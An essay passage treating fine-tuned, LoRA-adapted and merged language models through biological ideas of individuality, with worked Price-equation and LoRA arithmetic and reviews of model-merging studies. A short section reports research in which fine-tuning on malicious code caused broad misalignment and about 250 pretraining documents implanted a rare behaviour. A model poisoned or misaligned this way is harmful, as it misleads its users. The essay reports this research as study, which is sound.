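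Dependence is a better test of whether fine-tuning is growth or reproduction. A liver cell needs the rest of the body to stay alive and usually can't produce a new body. A fully fine-tuned model has its own complete set of weights, so it still works if someone deletes the base model or every other model fine-tuned from it. An adapter, however, does need its base. The hospital can shut down its model without affecting the games studio's, and either can be the starting point for a new model.

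It also matters whether developers actually fine-tune models that have already been fine-tuned. If they always started again from the original checkpoint, fine-tuned models would be like a pig's skin cells, which leave no descendants in the next generation of pigs. Each model could be very different from the base, but the differences would never accumulate. About four fifths of the recorded fine-tuned models came directly from an original checkpoint, which gives the genet view some support. The remaining fifth came from models that had already been fine-tuned, so changes do sometimes accumulate.

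Who owns the models may therefore affect how many individuals we count more than how the models were trained. Suppose one company sells an assistant that sends medical questions to one fine-tuned version and legal questions to another. If it gives each a fixed share of its servers and replaces both whenever it trains a new base, neither can outgrow the other or leave descendants. By Clarke's criterion, they are close to being organs of one individual. If instead a hospital made the same medical model for itself and a law firm made the same legal one, each model could spread, disappear or have descendants without the other, so they would be much more like two individuals. Most families on Hugging Face are closer to this second case, because their members have many different owners.

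### Small amounts of training, large changes

As with Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5, the amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model changes. Short or narrow training can change a model a great deal. Eicher cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning language models on maliciously written code made them misaligned well beyond coding, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

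Gilestro cites a related finding that about 250 pretraining documents were enough to give a model a rare behaviour, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The larger models saw about twenty times as much data, so the documents made up a far smaller share of their training, but the effect was no weaker. That share is therefore a very poor guide to how much the documents change a model.

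Long fine-tuning can also change very little, if the text is much like what the model already writes. We have to test two related models to find out how different they are, and the tests should go beyond the subject of the training. Suppose someone takes a model fine-tuned on bad code and trains it further as a medical assistant. A developer who checks only the new model's medical knowledge could miss a fault inherited from its parent.

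### Selection within and between families

Even if each fine-tuned model is an individual, selection can also act on the whole family of models that share a base. Developers might choose a family because its base is good or because many tools work with it, then choose a model within it. Selection can favour a trait at one level and work against it at the other.

George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects, and Clarke uses it to show what goes wrong when botanists count only genets or only ramets. Let w be the number of descendants a model leaves. Let z be 1 if the model has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of z is the share of models with the trait. W and Z are the averages of w and z within a family. If the families are the same size and descendants always inherit the trait exactly, then

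mean(w) × Δz = Cov(W, Z) + average within-family Cov(w, z),

where Δz is the change in the trait's share from one generation to the next. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. To calculate it, we take how far each quantity is from its average, multiply the two differences, and average the results.

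Suppose there are two families of four models each. The trait might be that a model comes with its training code, which other developers can reuse.

| Family | Models with the trait | Models without it | Mean descendants (W) | Share with the trait (Z) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 3, leaving 2 descendants each | 1, leaving 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 1, leaving 1 descendant | 3, leaving 2 each | 1.75 | 0.25 |

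Across both families, half the models have the trait, and the average number of descendants is 2. Family A is 0.25 above average in both descendants and the trait, and family B is 0.25 below average in both. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.0625 for each family, so the between-family term is +0.0625. It is positive because the family with more of the trait also has more descendants on average.

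Within each family, the models with the trait have fewer descendants than those without it. In A, each of the three models with the trait is 0.25 below the family's average for descendants and 0.25 above its average for the trait, and the product of these deviations is −0.0625. The model without the trait is 0.75 above average for descendants and 0.75 below for the trait, so its product is −0.5625. The average of the four products is −0.1875. The calculation for B gives the same average, so the within-family term is −0.1875.

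Adding the two terms gives −0.125. Dividing by the average of 2 descendants gives a change of −0.0625, so the trait's share falls from 0.50 to 0.4375. Counting gives the same result, since models with the trait leave 7 of the 16 descendants, and 7/16 is 0.4375.

Selection inside the families changes the mixture they pass on, so counting only families gives the wrong prediction. A leaves 9 descendants and B leaves 7. If each family passed on the mixture it started with, three quarters of A's descendants and a quarter of B's would have the trait, and its share would rise to about 0.53. But only 6 of A's descendants and 1 of B's have it, so its share falls to about 0.44. This is Clarke's first error, an error of prediction. If both levels favoured the trait, counting only families would correctly predict a rise but usually underestimate it.

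Counting only individual models gives the right total but explains it poorly, because it hides half of the trait's effect. Within each family, models with the trait leave one fewer descendant than models without it (2 instead of 3 in A, and 1 instead of 2 in B). Across both families, however, models with the trait leave 1.75 descendants on average and the others leave 2.25, a difference of only half a descendant. The difference shrinks because most of the models with the trait are in A, where models leave one more descendant than similar models in B.

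Clarke gives the example of a group of plants that share resources through their roots. Some have a mutation that lets them grow fast by taking from the shared supply without adding to it. They always outgrow the neighbours they are connected to, but they can become rarer overall because groups with many of them run short of food. A botanist who recorded only individual plants could predict the decline correctly without knowing why such fast-growing plants were disappearing.

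Clarke calls this second error philosophical rather than empirical, since the predictions are correct. It can still mislead anyone who tries to change the outcome. Suppose the owner of one model in A stops publishing its training code. Based on the simple average, we would expect the model to gain half a descendant. If the family keeps its advantage, the model should gain a whole one. But if A is successful because its developers share code, the family may do worse once several owners stop. The equation shows a difference between the families, but not whether shared code or a better base model explains A's success.

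Selection can also act on groups that aren't families. As Clarke points out, selection between groups of plants depends on which plants interact, and these may not all come from the same seed. Similarly, the models that one company runs on its servers may succeed or fail together even if they come from different base models. A researcher who grouped models only by ancestry could miss this.

Real inheritance is less exact than in the example, and the full Price equation has another term for traits that change between parent and descendant. This term may be large on Hugging Face. Suppose ten models have restrictive licences and ten have permissive ones, and each leaves two descendants. If 15 per cent of the descendants of the restrictive models switch to a permissive licence and nothing else changes, the permissive share rises from 50 to 57.5 per cent. Selection played no part, since every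 model left the same number of descendants. So although Laufer and colleagues found a drift towards permissive licences, this doesn't show that permissively licensed models have more offspring.

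## Adapters on a frozen base model

The contract-drafting model in the opening example consists of the company's original checkpoint and a small add-on. Removing the add-on restores the original model with every weight unchanged. Engineers can recover the medical model's original weights only if someone kept the old file. The add-on therefore looks more like a part than an offspring, yet engineers can copy it and send it to other machines without the base model.

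### How low-rank adaptation works

The leading kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Much of the calculation in a language model consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a *matrix*, a rectangular grid of weights. Full fine-tuning changes the numbers in the grid. LoRA leaves the grid W alone and adds a correction, so the model runs with

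W + (α/r)BA.

Training adjusts only the small matrices A and B. If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n. Engineers choose the *rank* r, usually a small number, before training. They also choose α, which sets the strength of the correction. With α = 32 and r = 16, the model adds 2BA to W.

For example, if B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), their product is a grid with the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers fill nine places, but every row has to be a multiple of A. At rank 2, each row could be a mixture of two rows, which allows more varied corrections.

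The saving grows with the size of the matrix. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 each, so engineers train 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 per cent as many as W has. At rank 2,048, A and B together would have as many numbers as W, so there would be no saving.

When the adapted model runs, A reduces the 4,096 numbers entering the matrix to 16, and B expands those 16 into 4,096 corrections. The model scales these corrections and adds them to the matrix's ordinary output. Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so the corrections are all zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base.

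Hu and colleagues guessed that such a narrow correction would be enough because the change a model needs for a new task has low rank. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even though the full rank was 12,288. A rank-4 adapter for GPT-3 took up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. A hundred adapters and the one base model they share would take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take up 35 terabytes.

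### One base, many adapters

Apple built its first generation of on-device AI around this saving. Apple (2024) describes a base model of about 3 billion weights that stays on the phone and a set of adapters for particular features, such as summarising messages. A rank-16 adapter takes up tens of megabytes. The phone loads the adapter it needs, keeps it in memory for a while and swaps it for another when the task changes. Apple compressed the base to an average of 3.7 bits per weight, so its 3 billion weights fill about 1.4 gigabytes. Ten fully fine-tuned copies would fill about 14 gigabytes, while one base and ten adapters should fit into less than 2.5.

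*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes tools that let developers train adapters for their own apps. According to Apple's guide, *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes, and 100 to 1,000 examples can teach a basic task. Developers keep their adapters on a server, and each user downloads the one that fits their device. Each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so developers have to train a new one when Apple changes the base.

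The guide now warns that the last version of the tools is not compatible with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone whose apps use adapters asks whether an update is coming. A reply, apparently from Apple staff, says the company is "no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". This applies to all these adapters, however well they worked and however many people used them. An app that included its own complete set of weights would not have depended on this decision.

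Apple still attaches adapters to an image model on its servers to run several photo-editing features, according to its 2026 account of its third generation of models. Its most powerful on-device model instead specialises by using experts, which are groups that hold most of its 20 billion weights. The phone loads a few experts for each request. It swaps them much as it used to swap adapters, but they are all parts of one model that Apple supplies whole. Being easy to swap is therefore not enough to make something a separate individual.

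A server can share one base model among many users. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains that a server can keep many adapters in memory with a single base and run several at the same time. A server with a hundred adapters holds one full set of weights but offers a hundred specialised behaviours, plus that of the base alone.

### A stem, a graft or a symbiont

A base model with many adapters resembles an aspen grove, where the other stems survive if one is felled, but they all die if the root dies. The comparison is weaker for how stems and adapters originate. An aspen root grows new stems from its own cells, so they carry its genes, apart from a few mutations. An adapter's weights start out random or at zero instead of being copied from the base, and training then fits them to the base and the new data. Stems also send sugar back to the root, whereas training an adapter leaves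 the base unchanged. An aspen stem can eventually have roots of its own, but an adapter never becomes a base by itself.

Grafting joins two parts with different origins. A grower cuts a shoot from one apple tree and fixes it to the roots of another, where it draws water and keeps bearing its own kind of apple. Godfrey-Smith mentions that all the Red Delicious trees in the world derive from one tree in Iowa. Shoots from that tree now grow on a great many roots, much as copies of one adapter can be installed on a million phones. In both cases the two parts have to be compatible; an apple shoot, for example, will not grow on an oak.

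An apple shoot was already a working piece of a tree before anyone moved it, so it can grow on several kinds of apple root and still bear Red Delicious apples. An adapter is more closely tied to its base. *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), by the computer security company Trail of Bits, describes an adapter as effectively a "diff", the programmer's word for a list of changes between two versions of a file. A list of changes is useful only with the version it was written for. An adapter can be applied to any base whose matrices are the right size, but raising a weight by 0.02 helps only if that weight was slightly too low.

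Lichens are a third possibility. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an alga or a photosynthetic bacterium. Godfrey-Smith notes that the photosynthetic partner can usually live alone, while the fungus generally can't without a lot of nutritional help. An adapter depends on its base in the same one-sided way. Like the fungus, it can also spread without its partner. The fungus can release spores that contain no alga, and a spore forms a new lichen if it meets a suitable one. Apple's outside developers sent out adapters without the base, to devices that already had it.

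The comparison has limits. Some symbionts can live with several kinds of host. An adapter can join any number of copies of one base model, but those copies are all the same kind of host, and even the next version of the base may be too different. A fungus also makes its own spores, whereas an adapter depends on people to copy it.

The lichen still seems the best comparison when people distribute adapters separately from the base. Godfrey-Smith finds it natural to say that in a partnership this tight, the fungus, the alga and the lichen as a whole all reproduce. He finds it a stretch to say that a goby and the shrimp that shares its burrow also reproduce as a pair, because each has its own young. By this standard, an adapter and a base form a fairly tight partnership, though only the adapter would be useless without the other.

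### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Adapters can learn as well as full fine-tuning, which weakens one possible reason for treating them as minor parts. In 2025, Thinking Machines compared the two methods on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. Adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but learned less efficiently when there was too much data for the adapter's size. In some tests, they also did worse when each training step used many examples, and a higher rank did not fix this.

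In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information each attempt provides. An attempt graded only as right or wrong yields about one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million numbers in which to store them. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, reports that adapters needed only about 67 per cent of the computing that full fine-tuning did.

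When an adapter does badly, the cause may be its settings. Thinking Machines found that the best step size for adapters was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a test that used the same step size for both would put one of them at a disadvantage. Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT* compares the methods on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. It recommends trying other step sizes and a higher rank before giving up on adapters, but warns that an improvement from one of these changes doesn't rule out other causes of the poor result.

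Models with equal scores can still differ in their weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) split each weight matrix into directions and ranked them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA often added *intruder dimensions*, the team's term for strong new directions that resemble none of the old ones. In LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, these appeared at ranks up to at least 256 but were absent at rank 2,048 in a version trained on mathematics.

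The new directions affect how much a model forgets. Adapters usually did less damage to a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task, but they could do more damage with large step sizes. In one LLaMA2 model trained on mathematics, the team reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength. Accuracy on the task fell by only 0.1 per cent, but the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by a third. This is good evidence that the intruder dimensions cause some of the forgetting.

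The two sets of findings are compatible, because Thinking Machines mostly measured how well models learned new material, while Shuttleworth and colleagues also measured what the models lost. Neither set supports a rule that adapter training is growth and full fine-tuning is reproduction. The difference in weights between the two methods fades at high rank and depends on settings such as step size, which shouldn't determine how many models there are.

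### Folding the adapter into the base

BA has the same dimensions as W, so an engineer can add (α/r)BA to W once and save the sum. The result is an ordinary set of weights with no separate adapter, and it gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding. If the company does this with its contract model, it can delete both the base and the adapter and the contract model will still work, so a part seems to have become a whole without any change in what it does.

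Folding an adapter into its base can produce an offspring even if the folded model behaves just like the base with the adapter attached. Godfrey-Smith's definition of reproduction requires a new thing of the same kind as its parent, but the new thing doesn't have to behave differently. A shoot on a vine bears the same grapes as a cutting planted from it, but only the cutting survives if someone digs up the vine. An adapter isn't an offspring of the base under this definition, because it can't run alone. The folded model meets the definition, since it is a complete model that can itself be copied, trained or adapted.

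However, folding an adapter into the base weights is not enough by itself to make a new individual. Hu and colleagues point out that a server can fold in an adapter for speed, subtract BA to get W back, and then add a different adapter for the next task. If every folding made a new individual, a server that switched tasks a thousand times a day would produce a thousand new individuals a day, though it never held more than one set of weights.

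So, as with further pretraining, the count depends on whether the company overwrites its only copy of the base or saves the folded weights beside it. If it folds in each of the hundred GPT-3 adapters separately and saves every result beside the base, it will have 101 full sets of weights instead of one. Its storage will grow from 354 gigabytes to about 35 terabytes, although every customer will get the same answers as before.

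If the company later finds a fault in the base, a single correction reaches every adapted model that still shares the base, though some adapters may need retraining. The folded models keep the fault until someone repairs each one. A developer who thinks of them as parts of the original could easily fix the base and assume that the folded models are fixed too.

Retroviruses do something similar to folding. Godfrey-Smith describes how they get an infected cell to copy their genes into its own DNA, which the cell later uses to make new viruses. But the viral genes stay together in one stretch of DNA, whereas folding spreads the adapter across the whole matrix. Someone who has only the folded weights can't tell whether a weight of 0.37 was once 0.35 plus 0.02 or 0.40 minus 0.03, but anyone who also has W can subtract it to recover the correction, apart from rounding.

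Mitochondria, which release energy in our cells, are another partial parallel. They descend from free-living bacteria and have lost most of their genes to the cell's nucleus, but they still multiply inside the cell on a partly separate schedule. A folded adapter has no such independence, because it can only be copied along with the whole model.

Folding can also affect later training. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, on six tasks in turn. After each task, they folded the adapter into the model and started a fresh one. The model lost its earlier skills much faster than a fully fine-tuned version did, and the lowest-rank adapters did worst. Each round added its own intruder dimensions, and these accumulated. The team sees this as a reason to keep adapters separate. Later models in a long line built by repeated folding may therefore be worse than those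 in a line built by full fine-tuning, even if the first models in both lines score the same.

### Adapters as a population of their own

Perhaps we should count the adapter itself. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that people have published a growing number of trained adapters on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. When someone who already has the base model downloads an adapter, they copy only the adapter. Godfrey-Smith accepts that genes, chromosomes and other fragments of organisms can form Darwinian populations, so the fact that adapters can't function without a base model doesn't rule them out.

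Suppose a million phones have the same base model, 400,000 of them with adapter X and 100,000 with adapter Y. Someone who counts only base models will find a million identical copies and won't see that X is four times as common as Y. If many users switch from Y to X next year, the number of phones with each adapter will change, but the number of base models will not.

When people combine adapters, counting the adapters is also simpler than counting the combinations. Trail of Bits notes that several can be stacked on one base. Ten adapters allow 45 different pairs, and a pair may exist for only one request, while the adapters last as files. Genes are similar, because a gene appears in many bodies alongside different genes and can outlast all of those bodies.

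Some adapters can become more common than others even though users choose an adapter for how the whole model behaves, which also depends on the base. The same is true of genes, whose effects depend on the other genes around them.

Inheritance is a greater difficulty. If developers start every adapter from random numbers and zeros, a popular adapter can have a million copies but no modified descendants. Selection can make that adapter more common, but later adapters won't build on its weights. When outside developers retrained an adapter for a new Apple base model, they could reuse their training examples, but the new adapter did not have to inherit any weights from the old one.

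Some adapters descend from other adapters. Apple trained one to recover the accuracy that its on-device model lost through compression, then used it to initialize the adapters for individual features, which makes those adapters siblings. If developers regularly started new adapters from successful old ones, improvements could accumulate in a line of adapters while the base model stayed the same.

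So the adapter is probably the better unit for studying selection when everyone has the same base, but if people also choose between bases, counting only adapters will miss part of the selection. A popular adapter could keep an old base in use after a better one appears, because the adapter won't work on the new one. That could hardly happen on Apple's phones, where Apple decides which base comes with each version of the operating system.

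## Merging models that were trained apart

The company in the opening example may want to combine its two models into one. Its engineers could average the weights of the medical and customer-service models, and the result might do both jobs fairly well. This often works for models that began as copies of one checkpoint but usually fails for models that began separately. Merging might therefore be a test of whether two branches are still parts of one individual, since branches whose weights can be averaged without loss have stayed compatible.

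### Averaging two sets of weights

If a weight is 0.30 in the medical model and 0.40 in the customer-service model, it is 0.35 in the merged one. The merged model is the same size as each parent and needs no further training. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) note in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* that many of the top models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open language models have been merged models.

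It is surprising that averaging two networks ever works, because a network's internal units have no fixed order. For example, a tiny network with two units can compute x − y for positive inputs x and y. In one version, the first unit receives x and its output is multiplied by +1, while the second receives y and its output is multiplied by −1. In another version, the two units are swapped. Both versions always give the right answer. In their average, each unit receives half of x plus half of y, and its output is multiplied by the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the merged network always outputs 0.

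Researchers test how compatible two models are by measuring the loss of blends on the straight line between their weights. Each blend has the weights αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are the two models' weights and α runs from 0 to 1. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss of any blend minus the average loss of the two models. If the models have losses of 2.0 and 2.2, and the worst blend has a loss of 2.9, the barrier is 0.8.

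Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used such a barrier, measured in errors, to find the point in training after which copies of a network reach the same solution. They copied image classifiers at different points in training, then trained each pair of copies on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training, a barrier appeared in all but the smallest network, and some blends did no better than guessing. When they made the copies later, the barrier disappeared. A small network called ResNet-20 needed to share only the first 3 per cent of its training, and the larger ResNet-50 needed to share 20 per cent. In two of the networks, the team also gave the later copies extra training, so that they spent as long apart as the early ones, and the barrier still did not appear, so the result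 depended on how much training the copies had shared and not on how long they had trained apart.

Pretraining can supply this shared history. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but they did find one between two models trained from the same random weights. Sharing a pretrained model does not guarantee a good merge, however. According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), models fine-tuned from one pretrained language model can end up in a few separate regions of low loss.

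### How the method affects the result

Models can also pass the test without a common parent. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tried to merge independently trained models from Pythia, a family of openly published research models. Two Pythia models with 1 billion weights had a barrier of 4.60, meaning that the worst blend gave the correct next token, on average, about a hundredth of the probability that the original models gave it. They then reordered and rotated the internal parts of both models, without changing either model's answers, to find the arrangement that made the blends work best. This lowered the barrier to 0.23, so the worst blend gave the correct token about four fifths of the original probability.

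This alignment works only for models with the same architecture, and it works better for some of these than for others. Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights still had a low barrier after alignment, but OLMo models of about the same size had a much higher one.

The merging method can also affect whether related models seem compatible. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained specialist adapters for five domains, including mathematics, code and safety, on small Qwen models. They kept training each one for up to five times as long as was best for that specialist alone. By then, plain averages of the five had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. They also tried TIES, a method that ignores small changes and resolves conflicts over the direction of a change before averaging. TIES did best with overtrained specialists, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points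 higher than it did with specialists trained to the usual stopping point.

Horoi and colleagues found almost the reverse in older and smaller models. Their image specialists were better at their own tasks after 2,048 training steps than after 256 (90.0 against 88.4 per cent), but merging the longer-trained specialists with TIES or two other methods gave models about 3 points worse. When the specialists had been fully fine-tuned, only plain averaging did no worse after the longer training, though it gave the weakest merges overall. Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to late training, when specialists mostly memorise a few difficult examples, which are then forgotten in merging. Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that TIES fared better in their study because they used larger models and adapters of higher rank. Nobody can yet judge from a single number how well two branches will merge.

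### Merging as sex

Gilestro, whose model of retraining came up earlier, argues in his September 2026 study that merging is to AI models what sex is to organisms. He tests the idea at three levels:

- an exact inheritance model, which is a computer simulation of how items of knowledge pass from parent to child
- small trained networks, such as image classifiers
- language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, which learn new skills through adapters on a frozen base.

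In this scheme, retraining a model on the output of a single parent is asexual reproduction. A rare item of knowledge may be missing from the sample the child learns from, and then neither the child nor its descendants can get it back from that line. Geneticists call this one-way loss Muller's ratchet. Merging is sexual reproduction, because one line can recover what it has lost from another line that still has it. Merging can also combine useful skills that arose in two different lines, which would have to compete in an asexual population.

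To test this in language models, Gilestro trained three specialists, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On easy tasks, the merged models scored higher than every specialist. With the smallest base, they scored 0.65 overall against 0.59 for the best specialist, averaged over five seeds (training runs with different random numbers), and with the 7-billion-weight base, 0.87 against 0.81 over three seeds. An unrelated base model gave a similar result. The advantage was clearer for TIES than for plain averaging, which was ahead in only four of the five runs on the smallest base.

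On hard tasks the advantage disappeared. With the 7-billion-weight base, a plain average of the specialists scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 0.50.

Dilution explains much of this. If one of three specialists moves a weight by 0.03 and the others leave it unchanged, the average moves by only 0.01. Gilestro compares this with blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are averages of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that, under blending, a rare useful variation would be halved at every cross and soon vanish. Mendel's work resolved the objection, because a gene passes to the offspring whole or not at all. Plain averaging therefore differs from sexual inheritance, and TIES is a little closer to it because it keeps some changes and drops others.

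### Conflict and drift

Two lines of organisms that live apart for long enough can lose the ability to interbreed. Gilestro asked whether models trained apart can also become impossible to merge, and if so, whether the cause is how long they train apart or something they learn.

He began with small image classifiers. Two trained from different random starts on the same task had a barrier of 0.04, and aligning their units reduced it to about 0.001. He then trained two networks on contradictory labels, so one might learn to call a picture a 3 and the other an 8. Their barrier was 0.502 before alignment and 0.497 after. As he raised the share of contradictory labels, the accuracy of the merged network fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

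He found the same effect in language models, using instructions such as "sort this list" that don't specify a direction. The two parents learned opposite conventions. The merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in the three runs, against 0.23 to 0.25 for either parent. Some loss was unavoidable because no model can answer one prompt in both ways, but a merged model that followed one parent's convention would have matched that parent's score.

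Training the models apart for longer did not cause this damage. In one test, two small networks learned different classes of image for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but averaging the two produced a network that scored 0.955. Language models with different skills merged better after longer training, with the merged model's score rising from 0.76 after one pass through the training data to 0.95 after twelve.

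So both the small networks and the language models lost the ability to merge when they had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had merely drifted apart. Biologists also describe a subtler incompatibility, in which two populations each pick up changes that are harmless by themselves but fail in combination. Gilestro saw hybrids fail this way in a simulation, where he had built in the bad combinations, but not in trained networks.

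The plain averages made by Kozodoi and colleagues are a problem for this conclusion. They became much worse when the five specialists were trained for longer, although nobody had tried to teach the specialists contradictory habits. The domains may have clashed by accident, for instance over how long an answer should be, but the team did not test for that. If they did not clash, training models apart for a long time can be harmful even without conflict.

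Gilestro also tried to predict failures before merging. He put the same questions to both parents in each of 39 pairs of specialists and counted how often their answers differed. Pairs that disagreed more tended to lose more accuracy when merged, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between their weights had no detectable link with the loss of accuracy. There were too few pairs to prove that comparing answers predicts failures better than comparing weights, but the result fits the toy network above, where two models with quite different weights gave identical answers.

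### Six generations of merging

In his longest experiment, Gilestro followed three lines of language models for six generations. In every generation, he trained each line on one new skill, such as answering science questions, and on some examples of its old ones. By the end, every line had been trained on all six skills, in different orders. He compared several rules for merging, with three seeds for each.

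| Rule | Accuracy after six generations |
|---|---:|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a contemporary from another line | 0.27 |

Merging a model with a stored ancestor worked better than merging it with a contemporary for all three random seeds. Gilestro compares the ancestor to a seed bank, which lets a plant population breed with its own past. The ancestor shares all of its descendant's conventions except those the descendant has learned since.

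Arithmetic may explain why merging with an ancestor is safer than merging with a contemporary. If the ancestor has weights w and later training changed them by d, an equal average of the two models is w + d/2, which undoes half of the later training. Averaging with a contemporary that has changed by e from the same starting point gives w + d/2 + e/2, which also halves the line's own learning but adds half of the other line's. Both kinds of merge did worse than leaving the models alone, probably because every line was going to learn all six skills anyway and had little to gain from merging.

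Two of the skills had clashing formats, because one required "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". In one version of the experiment, these two skills appeared only in the last two generations. Yet the lines that always merged with contemporaries still began to collapse in the fourth generation. Gilestro concludes that conflict affects how much damage each merge does, while something that grows with each generation determines when the damage becomes uncontrollable. It could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold, since the two rose together. This weakens the claim that only conflict makes merging fail, at least where lines merge repeatedly.

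Gilestro acknowledges that two Claude models wrote the code, ran the experiments under his direction and drafted the paper. Most of the language-model results come from only three to five seeds, so it would be good for another laboratory to repeat them.

### How fungi accept or reject a partner

A fungus grows as a mass of fine threads called hyphae. When two hyphae of the same species meet, they generally fuse. If they belong to different individuals, the fused cell soon dies, according to *Genetic mapping and nuclear interactions of an incompatibility response in Agaricus bisporus*, a study of the common button mushroom.

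A few genes usually determine whether two fungal strains can fuse and survive. *Transcriptome analysis implicates secondary metabolite production, redox reactions, and programmed cell death* reports 6 to 12 relevant places in the genome for three well-studied fungi, including the one that causes chestnut blight. A difference at any one of them is enough to kill the fused cells, but two strains might differ at thousands of other places and still fuse. This resembles Gilestro's finding that a clash over one shared convention does more harm than a large distance between weights.

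A match is good evidence, but not proof, that two threads belong to one individual. The bread mould *Neurospora crassa* has 11 such places, according to *Search for MHC/TCR-Like Systems in Living Organisms*. If each came in two equally common versions, two unrelated strains would match at all 11 about once in 2,048 meetings.

Such matches do happen between strains that behave differently. *Genomic differences between the new Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. apii* compares fungal strains from celery and coriander. One strain makes celery ill and another doesn't, yet their germinating spores fused with each other as readily as with spores of their own strain. A third strain also makes celery ill, and the researchers had found it on the same plant as the first, but those two never fused.

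Compatibility can also be partial, or depend on technique. *Mechanism of the Generation of New Somatic Compatibility Groups within Thanatephorus cucumeris* examined several points of contact between each pair of strains of the soil fungus *Rhizoctonia solani*, and allowed for pairs in which cells died at some points and survived at others. *Two genomes are better than one* describes how two biologists in 1975 began to join strains that would not normally fuse, by dissolving the cell walls and fusing the naked cells. Aligning two networks before averaging them is a similar technique. In both cases, the genes of the two strains or the conventions of the two models can still conflict afterwards.

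*het-B allorecognition in Podospora anserina is determined by pseudo-allelic interaction of genes* explains that fungi benefit from fusing selectively, because fusion can let in viruses and parasitic nuclei. Merging models carries a comparable risk. Li and Shen warn that a merged model may inherit unsafe behaviour from its sources. But weights have no mechanism for rejecting a harmful merge. Averaging them always produces a file, however bad, so the developer has to test it and discard it if necessary.

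### Why compatible models can still be two

According to *Natural Variation of Heterokaryon Incompatibility Gene het-c in Podospora anserina*, rejection between fungi "sets the boundaries for individuality". If we applied this to AI, two models would count as one individual for as long as engineers could average their weights without losing performance.

But separate individuals also fuse to reproduce. In the honey fungus *Armillaria gallica*, each spore grows into a mass of threads, and *Mosaic fungal individuals have the potential to evolve within a single generation* describes how two compatible masses fuse when they mate. They were two individuals beforehand, and their fusion starts a new one. A bull and a cow are also compatible but are separate animals, so being able to merge is more like belonging to the same species than like being the same organism.

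Failure to merge also does not show that there are two individuals. Suppose an engineer takes two identical copies of a checkpoint and reorders the internal units of one, as in the toy network. The two copies still give the same answers to every question, but their plain average may be useless. On Janzen's view they were one individual before the reordering, and it would be very strange if the reordering had created a second.

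Common origin is also neither necessary nor sufficient for compatibility. The copies that Frankle and colleagues made before training began had the same starting weights but could not be merged. The Pythia models that Li and Shen aligned had no training in common and merged fairly well. A developer who wants to know which models can exchange skills should test whether they merge, but the result does not determine how many models there are.

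### Two parents or one plant rejoined

Suppose the company merges its medical and customer-service models and keeps all three. The merged model meets Godfrey-Smith's definition of reproduction, which allows for more than one parent. (Folding an adapter into its base also adds weights together, but only the base is a parent of the same kind as the result.)

Merging two branches of one model family might produce a new individual, even if we follow Harper and count the whole family as one genet. Many plants can fertilise themselves, in which case the pollen and the egg come from the same genet. The seed still begins as a fertilised egg, so by Harper's definition it is a new genet. The models' common origin therefore doesn't establish that the merger is only two stems growing back together.

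If the company deletes both parents after the merger, it goes from two models to one, so there has been no multiplication, even though the merged model has two sources. The same can happen in fungi. After repeated fusions, according to *Observations on morphologic and genetic diversity in populations of Filoboletus manipularis*, "originally separate clones may act as a single individual".

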